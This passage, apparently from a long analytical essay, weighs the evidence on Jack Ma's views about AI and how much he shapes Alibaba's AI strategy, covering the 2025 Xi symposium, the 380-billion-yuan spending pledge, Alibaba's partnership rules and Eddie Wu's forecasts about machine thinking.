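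On 3 March he returned to the Yungu School with the leaders of Alibaba and Ant. AI had arrived faster than many people expected and society was unprepared for it, he said, according to Peng, in *Jack Ma makes rare appearance with Alibaba leadership to discuss AI*. "This change will come very quickly," he said in the version given by Chen Yangyuan (2026), in *Jack Ma and Top Alibaba, Ant Executives Discuss Schooling Changes*. The meeting also heard that working hours would fall and many occupations would disappear. Peng attributes that forecast to Ma, Chen to the participants in general. A longer account, Zhu, in *Jack Ma Visits Hangzhou Yungu School to Discuss AI*, again has him contrasting chips with hearts. (It carries a label stating that AI generated the article.)

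Ma's view of what separates people from machines hardly changed between 2017 and 2026, and neither did his advice to schools, but his timetable for the upheaval did. In 2017 he expected it to take 30 years, and in 2019 he told his audience not to worry, but by 2026 he thought nobody was ready. ChatGPT is a plausible reason for the change, since he named it himself in 2023. Yet he had also urged governments to move fast in 2017, so his tone in 2026 was partly a return to his earlier one, and his cheerfulness in the debate with Musk looks like the exception.

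In these later reports, he neither repeats nor retracts his claim that people cannot make anything smarter than themselves. The reports are short and selective, so he may still believe it.

### Can anyone test his claim?

Ma's 2019 claim now looks wrong on the ordinary meaning of "smarter". In July 2025 experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language and scored high enough for a gold medal. By late 2026 AI had proved results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This work is hard to dismiss as calculation or memory, and it bears on Ma's advice that schools rely on creativity as the human advantage.

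A defender of Ma could argue that a proof, like a game of Go, is either right or wrong, and that success in mathematics does not make a machine better than people at running a school. It would be a weaker defence to say that these systems learned from human mathematics, because every human mathematician does too. Musk's prediction that machines would surpass people in every way has not come true either, but the area in which people are clearly ahead has shrunk, as he said it would.

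Alibaba's leaders no longer talk about AI as Ma did in 2019. In September 2026 the company's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said machine thinking could one day be 1,000 times greater than human thinking, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026). He may have meant the amount of thinking rather than its quality.

It is harder to test whether machines can have wisdom, because Ma never settled on a definition. He told Musk that smartness comes from experience. But AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself, which is a kind of experience, so by that standard a machine was already smart in 2017. He also said that smart people know what they want and wise people know what they do not want. Companies train chatbots to refuse requests, but nobody can tell from a refusal whether a machine wants anything. When Ma said that wisdom comes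 from the heart and that machines have no heart, he assumed what he was trying to prove.

At the Yungu School in 2026 he was more specific and listed empathy, judgement and curiosity. Researchers can test these, at least as behaviour. John Ayers and colleagues tested empathy in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023). They had health professionals rate ChatGPT's answers to 195 medical questions from an internet forum against the answers doctors had posted there. The health professionals rated 45% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with under 5% of the doctors'. The comparison favoured ChatGPT because the doctors were volunteers writing short replies, but it still shows that a machine can produce words that people recognise as caring.

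Ma could say that producing such words is not the same as caring, and he may well be right. In an interview with The Economist, translated by 数智奔流 (2026) in *赫拉利：人类不必赢过AI，但知道去哪需要智慧*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari similarly distinguishes intelligence from consciousness, and simulating a feeling from having it. If this is what Ma means by "heart", no exam result or mathematical proof can refute him, because scientists have no agreed test for whether a machine feels anything.

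But then the heart offers much less protection than he suggested. A machine does not need feelings to do someone's job or to end up in charge of something important. Harari worries that people will voluntarily hand key decisions to machines for the sake of efficiency and convenience. Ma himself gave a small example of this in 2020, when he praised banks that let a machine decide how much to lend to a rice farmer.

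## How much does he influence Alibaba's AI direction?

Ma has real influence at Alibaba, but little of the evidence for it concerns AI. He has a say in who sits on the board, and he reportedly supported the removal of a chief executive in 2023. Reports show him asking for a lot of updates on AI, while the chief executive, Eddie Wu, and the chairman, Joe Tsai, set out the strategy and spending.

### The 2025 symposium

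On 17 February 2025, President Xi Jinping met private business leaders in Beijing, and state television showed him shaking Ma's hand. According to Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders*, Ma sat in the front row, as did Pony Ma of Tencent and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, a start-up whose AI model had startled Silicon Valley the month before.

Ma gave no speech at Xi's meeting with private sector leaders, and there is no record of him commenting on AI there. Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025) names six speakers: the heads of Huawei, the carmaker BYD, the farming group New Hope, Will Semiconductor, the robot maker Unitree and the phone maker Xiaomi. Bloomberg's *Xi hosts summit with Jack Ma, Chinese private sector leaders* (2025) conflicts with this list, citing state media as reporting that Xi gave his speech after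 listening to several business representatives, including Ma. Xinhua's list settles the question because it is the state news agency's own account, and Bloomberg's source was state media.

Chinese commentators drew up seating charts to work out which companies the government favoured (Gordon, 2025, *Not just Alibaba's Jack Ma*). The China analyst Bill Bishop thought the handshake and the front-row seat were "clear signs he has been rehabilitated" (da Silva, *What does Jack Ma's return to the spotlight mean?*). Others were more cautious, because Ma had not spoken and Chinese media had given him little coverage. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney thought Beijing was moving from crackdowns to "controlled engagement", in which private companies still had to serve national priorities such as self-reliance in technology.

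Investors seemed to react more to a company's absence from the meeting than to its attendance. Shares in Baidu, whose chief executive was not there, fell 7% that day, while Alibaba's closed 1.5% lower in Hong Kong, according to the AI-generated digest of Caixin's *Xi Emphasizes Private Sector’s Role in Rare Meeting with Business Titans* (2025).

The handshake is good evidence that the government had stopped shunning Ma. It tells us nothing about what he does at Alibaba.

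### The 380-billion-yuan pledge

On 24 February, a week after the symposium, Alibaba pledged to spend at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Fortune (2025) mentioned Ma's meeting with Xi in the first sentence of its report, so readers could easily conclude that the meeting led to the pledge.

The timing does not show that. According to Alibaba (2025), Wu had already told analysts on 20 February that the company would spend more on this infrastructure in the next three years than it had in the past decade, so the later announcement mostly added a figure to his promise. Wu's call came only three days after the symposium, which is very little time to plan spending on that scale. The announcement (Alibaba, 2025) does not mention Ma and traces the strategy to a letter that Tsai and Wu sent to shareholders in May 2024. Bloomberg likewise reports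 that the two decided in 2024 to bet heavily on AI.

Alibaba also had reasons to spend that were unrelated to Ma. DeepSeek had just shown what a Chinese rival could do, and Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon each planned to spend between $75 billion and $100 billion in 2025, according to *Alibaba's Big Bet* (Tech Buzz China, 2025). The symposium may have made Alibaba's leaders more comfortable announcing such a large sum, and Ma may have argued for the investment in private long before, but the dates are not evidence for either possibility.

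Alibaba has missed a spending target before. It pledged 200 billion yuan for its cloud business in 2020 but spent only 116.3 billion between 2021 and 2023, according to Caixin figures cited by Tech Buzz China. The new pledge seems roughly on schedule. By August 2026, halfway through the three years, Alibaba had spent about half the money, according to The Next Web (2026).

### His formal powers

Ma's formal position is the best-documented part of his influence. He and Tsai have permanent seats on the partnership committee, which consists of five to seven members of the Alibaba Partnership, while the other members must be elected. The committee proposes candidates for the company's board, all the partners vote on them with one vote each, and shareholders then vote on the winners. The partnership can nominate up to a simple majority of the board, but Alibaba counts only four of the ten directors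 as partnership nominees. Ma can remain a partner until he is 70, or longer if the other partners agree.

These rules give him a say in who governs Alibaba, which could matter a great deal in a crisis, but no authority over what its engineers build. The committee's other duties are running partner elections and managing part of a bonus pool. In April 2026 Alibaba set up a separate technology committee for AI, whose members include Wu Zeming, the chief technology officer, according to Caixin (2026).

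### What he built as chairman

Alibaba founded its cloud unit in 2009, when Ma was both chairman and chief executive. In 2014 it started a data science institute, which grew into the research arm DAMO Academy in 2017 and expanded into AI, quantum computing and chips, according to Tech Buzz China.

The dates and the positions Ma held are documented, but his personal part in these decisions is mostly inferred from his title. As chairman, he must at least have accepted units of this size, though he may have proposed them, argued for them or only approved them. Alibaba had its own data centres and researchers when ChatGPT appeared, and Ma deserves some credit for that because of his time as chairman, but this is not evidence that he has directed their work since he left.

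### The change of leadership in 2023

Ma may have contributed most to Alibaba's AI by helping to change its management. In 2023 Tsai and Wu, both at Alibaba since 1999, replaced Daniel Zhang as chairman and chief executive. They then refocused investment on AI and e-commerce, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba surges as comeback for Jack Ma’s empire takes hold* (2025).

The claim that Ma supported Zhang's removal comes from one unnamed person close to him, in the Bloomberg story that The Star published in September 2025. Someone close to Ma might well overstate his role. In the same story, Bloomberg reports that Ma posted messages on an internal forum in 2023, urging Alibaba to "correct its course" as its shopping rival PDD was about to overtake it in market value. This report is firmer evidence because Bloomberg states it as fact and many employees could read the posts.

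Bloomberg presents both interventions as responses to trouble in e-commerce. The unnamed person said that Alibaba's falling market share had turned Ma against Zhang, and did not mention AI. Ma may have wanted leaders who understood AI better (Wu has a technical background), but that is a guess. Zhang had invested billions of yuan in hypermarkets with Ma's approval, so Ma was partly responsible for the strategy that Tsai and Wu had to undo.

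Tech Buzz China goes further, claiming that Ma was calling for sweeping change inside Alibaba by 2023. It quotes him as telling a summit that year that AI was "not a multiple-choice question, but a mandatory one", but gives no source. The quotation is too poorly supported to rely on, especially since Ma was avoiding large stages in 2023 and a speech at a public summit would have been surprising.

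### Bloomberg's account of September 2025

The Bloomberg story in The Star is the most detailed account of Ma's return. People familiar with Alibaba told Bloomberg that he was more involved than at any time since he resigned as chairman in 2019. He wanted constant updates on AI and once messaged a senior manager three times in one day to ask for them. He was also "instrumental" in a decision to spend as much as 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) on subsidies to fight the retailer JD.com.

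Bloomberg named none of its sources, and it attributed both the three messages and the subsidy claim to one person. Alibaba did not reply to Bloomberg's questions. But several sources seem to have agreed on the general account, so Ma was probably quite active by then.

Bloomberg's report suggests that Ma had more influence over shopping than over AI. The one large decision it credits to him was part of a price war over food delivery and other fast deliveries. On AI, he asked questions and received information. His repeated questions could have put pressure on a manager, and he may also have given opinions, but Bloomberg reports no instructions from him about AI.

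Ma himself told cloud staff in April 2025 that he was getting daily updates on Qwen. The evidence for this is better, because Bloomberg's reporters reviewed a transcript, but Ma was trying to inspire his staff and so had a reason to sound closely involved. He told them that Alibaba's cloud platform, its own T-Head chips and Qwen were all crucial. In September 2026 Wu named AI models, chips and cloud as the three pillars of the new era, according to Yicai Global. Alibaba already had all three businesses when Ma gave his talk, so he was more likely describing the company's strategy than setting it.

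Ma may also influence people without giving orders. Bloomberg's sources said his presence on campus has complicated Alibaba's reporting lines because some employees regard him as the top decision maker. These employees may try to guess what he wants. However, senior managers apparently argue with him, and were trying to convince him that Alibaba would never again have 85% of the e-commerce market.

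### The appearances and the share purchase of 2026

Ma appeared with the people who run Alibaba's AI work at least twice in 2026, at the Yungu School in March and in a rice field in June. Eddie Wu, Wu Zeming and the chief scientist were with him in June, according to Shen. DIGITIMES noted that Tsai was absent.

Photographs document the rice planting, but its supposed message about AI is an inference. The words about endurance that gave the event its meaning came from Liu Zhenfei, not Ma. Liu chairs Alibaba's mapping service and wrote about the day on the company's intranet. The event shows that Ma has easy access to Alibaba's top engineers, but nobody has reported what he said to them.

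Yicai Global's report of Ma's share purchase in August 2026 relies on one unnamed source. Caixin (2026) adds slight support by citing its own unnamed sources for the same figure, although both outlets may have spoken to the same people. Ma is not a director, so he would not normally have to disclose a purchase of this size.

The reports differ on his motive. Yicai Global pointed to AI, while Caixin wrote that he and the executives wanted to shore up market confidence after a record share sale. These motives overlap, because Alibaba was selling HK$80 billion of new shares to pay for AI, and its share price had fallen 8.5% the day after it announced the plan. But Ma had also bought shares before, when AI was not the main issue. According to *Alibaba gains $13 billion in value* (Lim, 2024), news that he and Tsai had bought $200 million of shares added $13 billion to the company's value in January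 2024. Yicai Global says those purchases were meant to signal that the shares were too cheap.

Ma's purchase equalled less than 1% of the money Alibaba was raising, so it can hardly have given him more control. It suggests that he supports the AI spending, or at least wants investors to think he does.

### How observers read his role

Duncan Clark, who wrote a book about Alibaba, told Bloomberg that Ma has a "moral authority" to make big decisions and criticise executives. Clark does not think Ma manages the company day to day, but says Ma's displeasure can make it change course. This fits the events of 2023 well, if the unnamed source was right about them.

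Li Chengdong, who heads the Beijing think-tank Haitun, described Ma to Bloomberg as Alibaba's "biggest idol" and said his return meant that he was "no longer a risk". On this view, Ma matters for morale and as a political signal. Li had also told Bloomberg in February 2025 that Alibaba must have lost many clients because of its poor relations with the government. If so, Ma's handshake with Xi could have helped the cloud unit win customers and so helped pay for AI, even if Ma made no decisions about AI himself. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that it happened.

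Chen Weixing, who founded the ride-hailing app Kuaidi Dache, was much harsher. He said Ma was "living in the illusion of his own martial arts epic" and probably wanted to defeat the delivery company Meituan. Chen may be right about the subsidies, but his remark has little to do with AI.

Alibaba's own documents suggest that Wu and Tsai run its AI strategy. Wu explains it to analysts, and both men sign the letters to shareholders. In June 2026 Tsai told a conference in Paris that Alibaba was investing across the whole AI industry rather than betting on one part of it (Ye, 2026, *‘We’re all in’*). Even in its story about Ma's return, Bloomberg reported that Wu is leading the pursuit of AGI.

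These documents would look much the same if Ma were giving a lot of private advice, since companies rarely publish that kind of advice. But given these documents, the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks he directs the strategy. Clark could also be right that Ma can force a change. Nobody has reported a disagreement between Ma and Wu over AI, so we don't know who would win one.

### Ma's ideal and Wu's plans

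Two months before Ma told cloud staff that AI should serve people, Wu told analysts that "our first and foremost goal is to pursue AGI", according to Bloomberg. Wu also said AI's ability to replicate human intellectual and physical labour could reshape industries worldwide, Alibaba reported.

Wu went further in September 2026. Besides his forecast of a 1,000-fold lead for machine thinking, he said that machines already do 99.9% of physical work and would eventually do 99.9% of cognitive work, according to Yicai Global.

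The two numbers express the same forecast. If machines do 99.9% of all thinking and people do the other 0.1%, machines do 999 times as much as people. Wu put the machines' share today at less than 3%, or at most 3 parts to people's 97. To reach 999 to 1, that ratio would have to grow more than 30,000-fold, which fits his remark that there was room for growth of "tens of thousands of times". The figure of 1,000 therefore refers to the quantity of machine thinking, not its quality, though Wu also expected the quality to be high, with millions of AI scientists and experts in every specialised field.

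Wu's forecast is somewhat closer to Ma's ideal than it sounds. He expects human thinking to keep growing too, but more slowly, so machines' share could reach 99.9% without people thinking any less. He ended his speech by saying machines would take on heavy workloads and give people more time and creative space, which is close to Ma's old promise of a short working week.

Wu's plans for AI scientists and experts clearly conflict with Ma's 2017 rule that machines should do only what people cannot, since people already do that work. In their 2026 letter to shareholders, Tsai and Wu wrote that AI agents would take on "an ever-greater share of work in the digital economy", according to Alibaba. Ma's later wish that AI should "serve" people is vague enough that Wu can agree with it without changing his plans.

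Alibaba's plans are far more specific. *China's Alibaba unveils new powerful chip and ambitious AI model plans* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company intends to train a model with five to ten trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Its largest Qwen model at the time had 2.4 trillion. Alibaba also expects to have more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2032. Choices like these largely determine a company's AI direction, and no report connects Ma with them.

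Better evidence of his influence would be a safety policy he had asked for, or a product that Alibaba had changed or held back because of his concerns. Neither the long Bloomberg story in The Star nor Alibaba's announcements about its AI strategy contain any such example. Ma clearly has access to Wu, so he may have raised concerns privately, but there is no known case of his ideas about AI changing what Alibaba built.
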